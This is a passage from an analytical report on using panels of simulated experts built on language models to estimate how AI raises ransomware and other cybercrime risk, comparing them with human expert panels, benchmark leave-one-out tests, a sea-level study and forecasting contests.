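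GPT-5.1's experts split four to one in the same way, but its persona A did not give in. It correctly suggested that the others might be mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. A second round can therefore help if an expert works out why the estimates differ, but it can make the estimates worse if the expert just moves toward the majority. SaferAI's one-round procedure avoids that risk, but it would have averaged the two readings without anyone noticing.

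Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to specify the ransom among victims who pay, and ran both panels again. Every first-round estimate for Urgent was now within 6% of $550,000. They found the problem by reading the models' reasoning, which is easier than asking nine people what they had in mind.

### Ranking the benchmark tasks

Language models also help to prepare the questions. To put the BountyBench tasks in order of difficulty for the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues had a model rank them in four ways:

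- It gave each task a difficulty score without seeing the others.
- It estimated how long a person would need to solve each task.
- It picked the easiest task from the full list, removed it, and repeated this until no tasks were left.
- It did the same from the other end, picking the hardest task each time.

The methodology paper describes the same approach without the estimate of human time. In that version, the model scores tasks on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100, with examples of easy and hard tasks for reference.

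The researchers merge the rankings with a Borda count, a method that also serves for counting votes. In each ranking, the easiest task gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on up to the hardest. The final order depends on the total points. An invented example with four tasks shows how it works:

| Task | Difficulty score | Human time | Picking the easiest | Picking the hardest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
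| W | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Three of the four rankings swap a pair of neighboring tasks, each time a different pair. Because each swap appears in only one ranking, the totals still put the tasks in the order W, X, Y, Z. But a Borda count can't correct a mistake that appears in all four rankings, which is a real danger when they all come from language models reading the same descriptions. If a description makes a tedious task sound difficult, all four methods may place it too high.

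It is therefore important to compare the model's rankings with human judgment. In the nine-scenario study, a cybersecurity expert ranked a subset of the tasks, and the researchers compared that ranking with the model's. The methodology paper suggests measuring agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement among them. The four rankings in the example have a W of 0.73. Murray and colleagues report high agreement between the experts' rankings and the model's, but they don't give the figure alongside that statement.

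The researchers then choose about five tasks for the panel. They start with tasks spaced evenly along the ranking to cover the full range of difficulty. If one overlaps heavily with the others, they swap it for a neighbor that involves a different skill or type of attack. An error in the ranking can therefore affect the final curve by putting points in the wrong order or leaving part of the range uncovered.

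### What a rerun costs

Lorenz and Fritz spent $10.94 to run the whole ransomware elicitation with GPT-5.1 and $75.59 to run it with Claude Opus 4.1. Each run took about 11 minutes and produced 500 estimates (ten parameters, five benchmark tasks, five experts and two rounds), at about 2 cents per estimate with GPT-5.1 and 15 cents with Opus 4.1. The pilot's smaller set of questions cost $1.69 and took five minutes. If the other eight scenarios are about as large as the ransomware one, running all of them with GPT-5.1 would cost less than $100.

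Most of this text is input. In each ransomware run, the model read more than four million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text, and wrote at most about 300,000. Language models make it much cheaper to ask the questions but only somewhat cheaper to prepare them, because someone still has to describe the scenario, find the baselines, choose the benchmark tasks and put together the worksheet, just as for a human panel.

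Reruns were cheap enough to make testing the reworded ransom question practical. Lorenz and Fritz also used GPT-5.1 to repeat a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues, in which experts estimated how much the melting of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would raise the sea level. They asked the model the same questions with the original briefing, and again with measurements made after 2018 added at the start.

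The measurements showed how far the ice sheets' contribution to sea level had departed from its 2000–2010 trend. The difference was 0.1 millimeters for Greenland from 2018 to 2023, and 0.1 and 0.2 millimeters for West and East Antarctica from 2018 to 2020. All three differences were smaller than their margins of error, so the ice sheets had contributed about as much as the trend implied. Given this evidence, the panel lowered its median estimates by about 20% for every year and warming scenario. The median for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimeters, and the 95th percentile fell by 13%.

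A lower estimate makes some sense, since experts who expected melting to speed up would treat a few years without acceleration as mild evidence against their view. But a fifth is a large change to make to a forecast for 2300 based on three to six years of data. GPT-5.1's training data runs to September 2024, so it may already have included these measurements. If so, some of the drop came from placing them at the top of the prompt rather than from new information. Lorenz and Fritz present the exercise as a demonstration that a panel of language models can take in evidence that arrives after a human study has ended, and they make no claim about how large the change should be.

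Because a panel costs only $11 to rerun, analysts can also keep adjusting the prompt until the estimate looks right, then show readers only the last version. The runs that Lorenz and Fritz report cost about $530, while the whole project cost about $1,200, including preliminary and discarded runs. Such runs are normal when developing a new method. But if a company or regulator will act on the estimate, the analysts should choose the prompt, the base model and the number of runs in advance, and publish every run.

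## How closely do language models match the human experts?

Language models usually give probabilities similar to those of human experts, but their estimates of quantities often differ greatly. The evidence comes from comparisons with three human studies: the 2025 pilot, the ransomware panel in the nine-scenario study, and the 2019 ice-sheet study by Bamber and colleagues. SaferAI compared its LLM panel with the pilot's two groups and with the ransomware panel. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 questions from all three studies. Where the models disagreed with people, SaferAI's panel expected less harm than the experts did, while Opus 4.1 expected far more harm from the most capable AI.

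### SaferAI's panel and the nine experts

SaferAI's five simulated specialists estimated the same ransomware parameters as the nine human experts. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%.

The paper doesn't specify whether the 6% and 15% are relative differences or percentage points. This hardly matters for high probabilities, since a relative difference of 6% from 80% is about 5 points. It matters more for the chance that a victim pays, which has a baseline of 30%. A 15-point difference would be half the baseline, while a relative difference of 15% would be only 4.5 points.

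On either reading, the figures make the agreement look closer than it is, because they compare whole parameters rather than uplift. SaferAI gave the experts and the language model the same baselines, so much of each estimate was already shared. Suppose the experts think an AI would raise the chance of getting in from 60% to 75%, and the language model estimates 70.5%. Its estimate is 6% below theirs, but its uplift is 10.5 points instead of 15, which is 30% lower. When a step has a high baseline, even a panel that ignored the AI could look accurate. If the experts raised the chance of encrypting the data from 80% to 90%, a panel that repeated the baseline would be 11% too low, within the 15% maximum.

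Quantities leave more room to disagree, but part of the 70% gap may come from different starting figures rather than different views about AI. The nine experts started from $550,000, the average among victims who pay, while the risk model uses $165,000. A language model that started from $165,000 would be 70% below the experts before either had allowed for any help from AI.

There was also a real difference in reasoning. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that their LLM panel was much more pessimistic about how useful an AI that solved all of Cybench would be, because Cybench contains only capture-the-flag puzzles. Group B, the more cautious of the two human groups in the pilot, made the same argument. When SaferAI compared its panel's estimates with the pilot's, both the trend and the reasons closely matched Group B's.

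The language model's estimates also rose less steadily with task difficulty than the experts' did. For some parameters, it gave a lower value for a harder task than for an easier one. This contradicts the question's premise that an AI able to solve the harder task can also solve the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each task was to the attack step, or that its judgment of difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking. They also note that the human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give rising estimates.

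Lorenz and Fritz's results support that last explanation. Their ransomware run produced 500 estimates from only 100 calls, so each call must have covered several benchmark tasks. Every simulated expert estimated a higher ransom for each harder task. A smooth curve may therefore show only that the estimator could see the whole list of tasks.

### The pilot's questions

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the 2025 pilot, neither base model could have memorized the human answers. SaferAI published them in March 2025, after the training data ended for both GPT-5.1 (September 2024) and Opus 4.1 (January 2025).

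Averaged over the five tasks, the estimates from GPT-5.1's panel were 5.0 percentage points from group A's. Those from Opus 4.1's panel were 12.8 points from group A's and generally higher. The two human groups' estimates were 16.6 points apart, so both language models were closer to group A than group B was.

This test is less demanding than it sounds because it compares each language model with the nearer of two human groups. The groups were too far apart for any model to be close to both. Since GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from group A, it was at least 11.6 points from group B on average. Opus 4.1 was further from group B, by about 29 points if it was above group A on every task. Nothing in the pilot shows that group A was the better group to agree with.

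The models differed most from the human groups on Unbreakable, the third task. The two language models estimated the attackers' chance of success at between 51% and 61%, while the human groups averaged 39% and 30%. The models' estimates were also higher than any individual expert's in Murray and colleagues' published data. The highest of those was 50%, and that expert lowered it to 45% after the discussion. Lorenz and Fritz wrote in the first version of their paper that the models' estimates fell within the range of human judgments across tasks, but this was not true for Unbreakable.

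Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the task's long first-solve time may have misled the language models. Two members of group A had suspected that this time was misleading, and if they were right, they noticed something that the models missed.

Much of GPT-5.1's disagreement with group A comes from one task, Unbreakable. GPT-5.1's average gap of 5.0 points over five tasks adds up to 25 points, and Unbreakable accounts for at least 12 of them. On the other four tasks, GPT-5.1 differed from group A by at most about 3 points on average. Opus 4.1's gaps add up to 64 points, of which Unbreakable accounts for at most 22, so its average gap on the other four tasks was at least 10 points.

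However, five rising numbers are easy to match. Someone who knew only the 25% baseline and the order of the tasks might have guessed 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Those guesses are less than 4 points from group A's estimates on average, which is closer than GPT-5.1's were. Such a rule is easy to pick after seeing the answers, and a flatter one would have matched group B instead. The result shows that GPT-5.1, like group A, predicted that an AI that solves hard puzzles would greatly help criminals, but it is weak evidence that the two agree in any finer detail.

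### How many attacks?

On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found the same split as SaferAI. Both of their panels were close to the nine experts on the probabilities, but there were large gaps on the quantities. The table shows the gaps for the two counts in the risk model, the number of gangs and the number of attempts each gang makes in a year. It gives the median final-round answers for an AI that can solve the hardest BountyBench task. The last column multiplies the model's baseline loss of $102 million by the increase in attacks and leaves everything else unchanged.

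| | Gangs | Attempts per gang per year | Attacks per year | Times baseline | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1 | $102 million |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 | 6 | $610 million |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 | 4.2 | $430 million |
| Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 | 79 | $8 billion |

These products are only illustrations, because the median of a product is generally not the product of the medians, and an expert who expects many new gangs may expect fewer attempts from each. Correcting for this would probably not close the gap, since Opus 4.1's panel expected about 13 times as many attacks as the human experts did and 19 times as many as GPT-5.1's panel did.

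Its figures are possible, but they imply an enormous change. SaferAI had assumed that about 200 gangs of this size exist, so an increase to 175 would require most of them to switch to this kind of attack, or many new gangs to form. The 900 attempts are six times the 150 that SaferAI calculated from the hours a ten-person gang can work without AI. An AI that did most of the work could remove that limit, though the gang would still have to negotiate with its victims and avoid the police.

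GPT-5.1 seems to agree well with the human experts in the table, but that depends on which human numbers one uses. GPT-5.1 expects 30% fewer attacks than the experts when final medians are compared, and 69% fewer when its averages are compared with the experts' first-round averages, almost entirely because the human estimates change. The experts' first-round averages, 52 gangs and 524 attempts, imply about 27,000 attacks, while GPT-5.1's averages, 27 and 312, imply about 8,400.

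The first-round averages for the easiest task are also revealing:

| | Attacks per year, easiest task | Attacks per year, hardest task | Increase from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 7,800 | 27,200 | 3.5 times |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,600 | 8,400 | 3.2 times |
| Opus 4.1 | 3,700 | 170,700 | 46 times |

For an AI that can solve only the easiest task, both language models estimated far fewer attacks than the human experts did. As the tasks got harder, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed below the experts' by roughly the same factor. Opus 4.1's estimates rose from half the experts' figure to six times that figure, so it is misleading to call the model more alarmist than the experts overall.

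The ransom estimates show a milder version of this. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask the language models for the same average the experts were estimating, all three panels started near $550,000. For the hardest Cybench task, the first-round medians were $750,000 for the experts, $700,000 for GPT-5.1 and $1 million for Opus 4.1. GPT-5.1 was within 10% of the experts at all five levels.

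### The same reasons, different numbers

Opus 4.1's average for the number of gangs was already 6.5 times GPT-5.1's in the first round, before any feedback, so the gap between the two language models didn't come from their simulated discussions.

Their written reasons don't explain it either. In the second round, every simulated expert on both panels named a non-technical limit on the number of gangs or attempts, such as the police, a crowded market or how many gangs the ransomware operators can take on. GPT-5.1's panel described an AI that solves the hardest task as a "near-senior automated exploit assistant" and roughly tripled the number of gangs. Opus 4.1's panel wrote of the "democratisation of technical aspects" and multiplied the number by about 18. Each description fits its number, but neither gives a reason why the number shouldn't be half or twice as large.

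Lorenz and Fritz found that this was true more generally. They had a newer language model, GPT-5.5, label 1,862 written reasons from the human and simulated panels according to 11 patterns, such as naming a technical limit or questioning whether the benchmark task is relevant. They tested how well the patterns predicted the size of the uplift. The panel and the question alone explained 27.1% of the variation, and adding the patterns raised this to 28.9%.

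This makes it hard to check an LLM panel by reading its reasons. A reviewer could read both panels' reasons for the number of gangs, find all the right considerations in each, and still have no basis for choosing between 27 and 175. Human experts have the same difficulty, since it is hard for anyone to say how much the risk of arrest should reduce a count. But the nine experts at least drew on separate careers when they chose their numbers, and a reviewer can ask them about specific gangs they have followed.

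### How small gaps multiply

Even the close agreement on probabilities can leave a noticeable gap in the total. Suppose a language model is 6% below the experts on each of the five technical steps that the ransomware panels estimated. Its chance of a successful attack is then lower by a factor of

0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.73

or 27%, although no single step looks far off. If the gaps go in different directions, they mostly cancel out. With three steps 6% above the experts and two steps 6% below, the product is only 5% above theirs. An average gap is therefore not enough to judge how well a model will do on the total. An analyst also needs to know whether the model leans the same way on every step.

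The quantities are also multiplied together, and the gaps between the model's and the experts' figures are larger for these than for the technical steps. If the same model's figures for the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack are each half the experts' figures, its total is one eighth of theirs. Including the 27% reduction from the technical steps lowers it to about one eleventh. Comparing the parameters one at a time would show no difference of more than a factor of two.

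Murray and colleagues found a gap of about this size. They compared human and model estimates of the rise in total risk from the best AI systems of autumn 2025 and from an AI that had reached saturation, meaning it could solve even the hardest tasks on both benchmarks. The human experts' estimates were much higher in both cases, in places more than ten times as high. Some of the gap comes from the long upper tails of the human estimates, which pull up the average.

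Murray and colleagues conclude that their LLM-based totals may be too low throughout, including in the eight scenarios for which they have no human estimates. In two of these, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, the model's estimates imply that the AI systems of 2025 would slightly reduce the harm. The model's output attributed this to unreliable tools hindering skilled attackers. That is possible, but a panel that tends to underestimate would also be expected to produce this result.

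The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but suggest that the results can still help with comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. These comparisons are reliable only if the language model's estimates are off by a similar factor everywhere, and in the ransomware risk model they weren't. The language model matched the experts on probabilities but gave much lower estimates of quantities, which would make AI's effect on the number of attacks look too small compared with its effect on their success. The study also found that the number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of added risk in any of the nine scenarios. Since most of those estimates came from the language model, this finding may result more from its low estimates of quantities than from how cybercrime works.

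### Sea level

The ice-sheet study is the only one of the three outside cybersecurity. Its experts estimated the ice sheets' contribution to sea level at several dates up to 2300. Lorenz and Fritz used the answers of 14 of those experts, repeatedly drawing five at random to match the size of their LLM panels. A panel of 14 simulated experts running on GPT-5.1 gave almost the same results as the five-member LLM panel.

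The language models' estimates were close to the human experts' for the nearer dates and further away for the later ones. As in the ransomware results, the models and people agreed where the question left little room to disagree. Over a few decades, measurements and the slowness of large ice sheets limit what a well-informed person can believe. Over centuries, estimates depend on how one thinks the ice will behave in conditions nobody has observed, just as estimates of the number of gangs depend on what one thinks a much better AI would do to a criminal market.

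Unlike the pilot, the ice-sheet study was published years before either model's training cutoff. Its results may be in the training data, along with many other sea-level projections, so the models' agreement on the nearer dates is weaker evidence than a match on unpublished answers would be. But the models were evidently not just reproducing the study, because they did not match it for 2300.

### Too cautious or not cautious enough?

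SaferAI's results suggest that language models underestimate the risk compared with human experts. An analyst who had read only those results might adjust every LLM estimate upward. But Opus 4.1's estimates for the hardest task are already far above the experts', so this adjustment would widen the gap.

Lorenz and Fritz provide the clearest evidence on the cause. They gave GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 the same worksheet, personas and procedure, and got 27 gangs from one and 175 from the other. Only the base model differed, so this choice alone can determine whether a panel's estimate is below the human experts' estimate or far above it.

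SaferAI's panel gave much lower estimates than Opus 4.1's, and the reason is less clear. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same company as Opus 4.1, so knowing who made a model doesn't help predict whether its estimates will be high or low. But SaferAI also used different prompts, and the warnings in them about overconfidence and AI errors could have lowered the estimates. Running SaferAI's prompts on Opus 4.1, and Lorenz and Fritz's on Sonnet 4.5, would separate the effects of the prompt and the model. At the prices Lorenz and Fritz paid, this would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most.

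Combining several base models wouldn't have fixed the problem here. The average of GPT-5.1's and Opus 4.1's figures for the hardest task is about 83,000 attacks, seven times the human figure. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large numbers, is about 36,000, three times the human figure. With only two models, one extreme answer can skew the result. A median over many models would be more robust, provided that they don't all err in the same direction.

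Earlier work outside cybersecurity also found imperfect agreement. Lorenz and Fritz cite a 2024 study in which Mueller and colleagues asked human experts and an AI panel to rate scenarios of the future. The two sets of ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.64, and the AI's ratings were more extreme and more positive. Mueller and colleagues tried to build "digital twins" of particular experts but did not succeed.

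### A small and overlapping body of evidence

These comparisons use answers from very few experts. The pilot supplied five complete sets, the ransomware panel nine and the ice-sheet study 14. Lorenz and Fritz note that few expert elicitations publish each participant's answers, which limits the possible comparisons.

The studies by SaferAI and by Lorenz and Fritz are not independent either, since they share an author, Mario Fritz, and use similar personas. On cybercrime, both groups also compared their language models with the same two human panels. If the nine ransomware experts were unusually worried about new gangs, SaferAI's panel and GPT-5.1's would both look too cautious for the same reason. Both groups found close agreement on probabilities and large gaps on quantities, which shows that the pattern holds across language models and prompts, but not that it would hold with other experts.

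Specialists regard the question as open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, reports that some workshop participants objected to simulated experts as new and lacking empirical validation, while others found their high correlations with human estimates promising. It also reports strong interest in testing whether the method can replace human panels, and notes that the standard of comparison is itself uncertain because the human groups disagreed.

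The base models in these comparisons all date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Lorenz and Fritz ran two models from early 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, but used them to predict benchmark scores, not to repeat the human studies. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were available at the same time, yet their estimates of the number of attacks differed by a factor of 19, so the results for the 2025 models are a poor guide to how a newer model would answer.

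Repeating the comparisons with current models would cost little, but the results would be harder to interpret. The pilot's estimates and some of the ransomware panel's are now public, so a newer model may have been trained on them. Avoiding this problem would require a new human panel whose estimates stay private until the language models have produced theirs.

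## Do the estimates pass tests with known answers?

Nobody can check an estimate of 27 gangs, or of 175, against a real outcome, because the question assumes that every gang can use an AI of one exact level of ability for a whole year. Real criminals will use a changing mix of models against companies that change their defenses. Researchers can instead give language models similar questions with known answers, and check whether the estimates change sensibly when the evidence or the scenario changes. Lorenz and Fritz treat these as conditions that any reliable estimator has to meet. An estimator could meet them and still be wrong about attacks.

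### Estimating a hidden benchmark score

The main test uses the published results of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. SaferAI also used two of the benchmarks, BountyBench and Cybench. The third is CyberGym, in which agents try to write working demonstrations of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. Lorenz and Fritz hide one result, show the panel all the others and ask it for the missing number. They repeat this for each result, a procedure called leave-one-out testing.

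BountyBench scores each of ten agents on detecting, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. A panel estimating how often Anthropic's Claude Code patches a vulnerability, where the correct answer is 87.5%, sees that it detected 5% of them and exploited 57.5%. The panel also sees the other nine agents' scores on all three tasks. Cybench, with 20 agents, and CyberGym, with 23, have only one score per agent, so the panel sees only the other agents' scores.

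Lorenz and Fritz made 400 calls per base model on Cybench, exactly enough for 20 agents, five personas and four versions of the evidence. That leaves no calls for a mediator or a second round, so the test covers the base model and the personas but not the discussion that makes the procedure a Delphi study.

For five base models, Lorenz and Fritz report Brier scores, which measure the squared error of a probability. An agent's average Brier score is

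q(1 − q) + (q̂ − q)²

where q is the agent's true success rate and q̂ is the panel's estimate. The first term depends only on the agent, so every panel gets the same amount from it. Subtracting it leaves the panel's own squared error. The table shows the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points, which can serve as a typical error. The last row applies the same measure to a simple rule that predicts the average of the other agents' scores (on BountyBench, their scores for the same type of task).

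| Base model | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Average of the other agents | 17 | 26 | 20 |

Four of the five models do about equally well and clearly beat the simple average. The fifth, an older Meta model called Llama 4 Maverick, does much worse on Cybench. The error measure used here gives extra weight to large misses. The mean absolute error on Cybench, which is the plain average miss, is 4.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1.

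Errors this small are possible only if the estimates rise and fall with the true scores. For the four better models, these errors imply correlations of at least 0.9 on all three benchmarks, but for Llama 4 Maverick on Cybench the minimum is only 0.73.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, tested only GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, on shorter lists of 16 Cybench agents and 12 CyberGym agents. It reported correlations between 0.87 and 0.95. The lowest was GPT-5.1's on Cybench, where the revised results imply at least 0.97. The increase may come from the longer list rather than better estimates. That list runs from an agent that solved 5% of the tasks to one that solved 93%, and a wider spread of scores raises the correlation even if the errors stay the same size.

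Lorenz and Fritz also measure calibration error by grouping estimates of similar size and comparing each group's average estimate with its average result. On CyberGym, the models' calibration errors range from 2.1 to 4.5 points. A perfectly calibrated panel would rarely show an error above 0.6 points by chance, so the models are slightly but measurably miscalibrated. On the other two benchmarks, which have only 40 tasks each, chance alone could explain every model's calibration error. The test is lenient because estimates that are too high and too low can cancel out within a group, which is how Llama 4 Maverick passes it on Cybench despite a typical error of 17 points.

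### What the names contribute

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test with some information removed to see what the panels rely on. In one version, the panel gets only numbers and isn't told which agents or benchmark they come from. A second version reveals the benchmark, a third reveals the agents, and the full version reveals both.

In the revised results, the correlation on Cybench and CyberGym is negative when the names are hidden and rises above 0.9 when the panel is told which agents are being tested. Telling it the benchmark has much less effect. On BountyBench, by contrast, the correlation in the first version of the paper was already about 0.82 without any names, because a table with three columns shows that patching is easier than detecting. Averaging each column gives a correlation of 0.79.

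The rise from below zero to above 0.9 is less dramatic than it looks, because the negative starting point is a product of arithmetic. Suppose three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%, and one score is hidden. With nothing else to go on, a sensible guess is the average of the two visible scores, which is 40% when the 10% is hidden, 35% when the 20% is hidden and 15% when the 60% is hidden. The guesses fall as the true scores rise, so sensible guessing gives a correlation of −1, not 0. In the first version of the paper, the correlation on CyberGym without names was between 0.5 and 0.7. Anonymous scores shouldn't produce a correlation that high unless something else, such as the order of the list, reveals the answer, so the revised figure is easier to believe.

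The errors in the table show that the names still make a real difference. But the names help by revealing how good the AI is, and using them this way takes little knowledge of cybersecurity. One crude rule is to put the nine Anthropic models on the Cybench list in order of release and guess that each scores halfway between its neighbors. For the seven models with a neighbor on both sides, the guesses miss by 5 or 6 points on average, depending on the order of two models that came out together. The guess for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is exactly right, at 60%. The panels did better than the rule, since their average miss of just under 5 points covers all 20 agents, including some that are harder to place. But the difference is small enough that the panels' result doesn't have to reflect an understanding of hacking.

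Some of the descriptions that came with the names also contained hints about the answers. Lorenz and Fritz generated the descriptions automatically from the developers' documentation and publications about the agents. The one for Gemini 1.5 Pro on Cybench includes the phrase "lower success", and the one for o1-mini includes "limited autonomous task completion". Four of the 20 Cybench agents, including the two with the highest scores, have no description. Running the test with names alone would show how much the hints helped, and would cost about $14 with GPT-5.1 at the prices Lorenz and Fritz paid.

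The paper's example of good reasoning led to an estimate that was far too high. Without the models' names, one simulated expert treated the scores as a series of steps and put the missing agent at 32.5%. With the names, the same expert argued that GPT-4o is weaker than the recent Claude models but "clearly stronger than o3-mini", which scored 22.5%, and settled on about 30%. Lorenz and Fritz call both estimates reasonable and present the second as better informed. GPT-4o actually scored 12.5%, well below o3-mini. The argument reads as convincingly as a correct one would, though this is only one expert's answer and the panel averages are much better.

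The hardest-task question describes a hypothetical AI by one benchmark task and doesn't name it, so the panel can't look up related models or compare version numbers. The evidence test shows that language models make good use of information about a specific AI, but it doesn't show that they can work out what an AI could do for a ransomware gang from a description of a benchmark task.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

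BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so neither model can have memorized those results. Cybench is older, and both models' training data could include its early results.

In the first version of the paper, Lorenz and Fritz argued that memorization was unlikely because the models did worst on Cybench without names and gained most from having them. They expected a model that had memorized the results to show the opposite pattern. But such a model would need the names to retrieve the right results, so memorization would also produce poor estimates without names and good ones with them.

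The revised paper has two better checks. In the first, Lorenz and Fritz asked each model for the agents' Cybench scores without showing it any other results or descriptions. GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, around four and three times their errors in the main test. The models therefore can't simply have recited the scores. In the second check, the researchers kept only agents whose results came out after a model's training data ended:

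| | Agents | Average miss, all agents | Average miss, later results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 4.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 8 | 4.9 points | 6.7 points |

Both models did somewhat worse on the later results, though Lorenz and Fritz found that chance could explain the differences. With eight agents, a modest benefit from memory would be hard to detect. A large benefit is unlikely, since an average miss of 6.7 points is still far smaller than that of the simple average.

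The same argument doesn't cover GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which came out after all three benchmarks and are among the agents on the CyberGym list. Lorenz and Fritz include them, along with Llama 4 Maverick, to see whether the method works with models that anyone can download, and they don't claim the results are free of contamination.

### SaferAI's checks

SaferAI tested its procedure before using it for eight of the nine cybercrime scenarios. Otter Quarks and colleagues describe the tests in a 2025 technical report on LLM-simulated expert judgment, and Murray and colleagues summarize them in the methodology paper.

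Only one of the tests has measured answers. The language model read descriptions of Cybench tasks and predicted their first-solve times, and its predictions reflected the real differences in difficulty. This skill is useful for ranking the BountyBench tasks, which have no solve times. However, it is a judgment about puzzles, and the Cybench times had been public since 2024.

Two more tests check whether the estimates move in the right direction. In the first, the researchers checked whether estimated uplift rises as the benchmark task gets harder. It generally did, with exceptions in the nine-scenario study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025). In the second, they made the attackers more capable or the defenses stronger, and the estimates moved the right way. A panel that failed this second test would be useless, but passing it requires only knowing that skilled attackers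 succeed more often and that good defenses stop some of them. The test doesn't check the size of the change, such as whether a company's stronger defenses should lower the chance of a break-in by 5 percentage points or by 30.

The fourth test was the comparison with the pilot's two human groups, in which the model resembled the more cautious one.

Murray and colleagues also checked internal consistency, using AI systems with results on both Cybench and BountyBench. An analyst can use either score to find the hardest task such a system solves, then ask the panel what that implies for a parameter. If the two benchmarks measure much the same ability, the two answers should be close. They found that the answers always came within 3.6 percentage points of each other, or within 5.73% in relative terms, and concluded that the estimator is internally consistent.

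Those two figures are consistent only if they describe whole parameters, baseline included, because 3.6 points is 5.73% of about 63. The shared baseline therefore makes the agreement look closer than it is, as in SaferAI's comparison with the nine experts. If the uplift is 15 points, a difference of 3.6 points is about a quarter of it. The check does rule out very large differences between the estimates from the two benchmarks, which would have made them worthless. Murray and colleagues warn that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

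### From a benchmark score to an attack

The argument for trusting LLM panels' estimates about attacks is roughly that the panels draw on extensive information about AI systems and cybersecurity tasks, give accurate numbers when someone can check them, and adjust those numbers sensibly when the question changes. The same abilities should help when nobody can check the answers. A similar argument justifies consulting human experts. A panel that couldn't predict how well a known agent does on a known benchmark would deserve little trust on harder questions, and Llama 4 Maverick's result on Cybench shows that a model can do badly on this kind of test.

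However, the two kinds of question have little in common beyond their subject. In the leave-one-out test, the panel gets many results of the same kind and predicts one more. To estimate the number of ransomware gangs, it gets one baseline and no examples of how an AI of known ability changed that number. A benchmark score also depends only on the agent and its tasks, while the outcome of an attack depends on people who react to each other. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge this gap and call it structural.

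In the paper's results, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 have nearly identical leave-one-out errors on all three benchmarks, yet their estimates of the number of ransomware attacks differ by a factor of 19. At least one of those estimates must be badly wrong, and nobody could tell which from the errors, so the leave-one-out test can't validate either estimate.

The scores also cover only one kind of parameter, success rates between 0 and 100%. None of the hidden answers is a count or a dollar amount, where the large disagreements are. Researchers could test those quantities using existing records. For example, they could hide one year's number of known ransomware victims, or one industry's average recovery cost, and ask a panel to estimate it from the rest. That would at least test whether a model handles quantities well, though it would involve no uplift from AI.

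### The forecasting record

Forecasting offers a much larger set of questions whose answers can be checked, and language models have improved at it quickly. The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, it combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. The models make their forecasts before the answers are known, so they can't have memorized them.

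The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the models by 0.017 Brier points and projected that the models would catch up in November 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the models had probably caught up, earlier than projected.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions, so comparing them depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions concern weather, sports and finance, where access to data matters more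 than judgment. New AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

A competition on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an outdated human score because professionals and AI bots compete in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot, but the near tie between the teams supports the view that the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on questions of this type.

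In the same results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the top ten did. Adding more forecasters to an average doesn't help if most of the new ones are worse. Past scores show which bots to keep on Metaculus, but anyone assembling an LLM panel to estimate uplift has no such scores to choose by.

### Why the record transfers only in part

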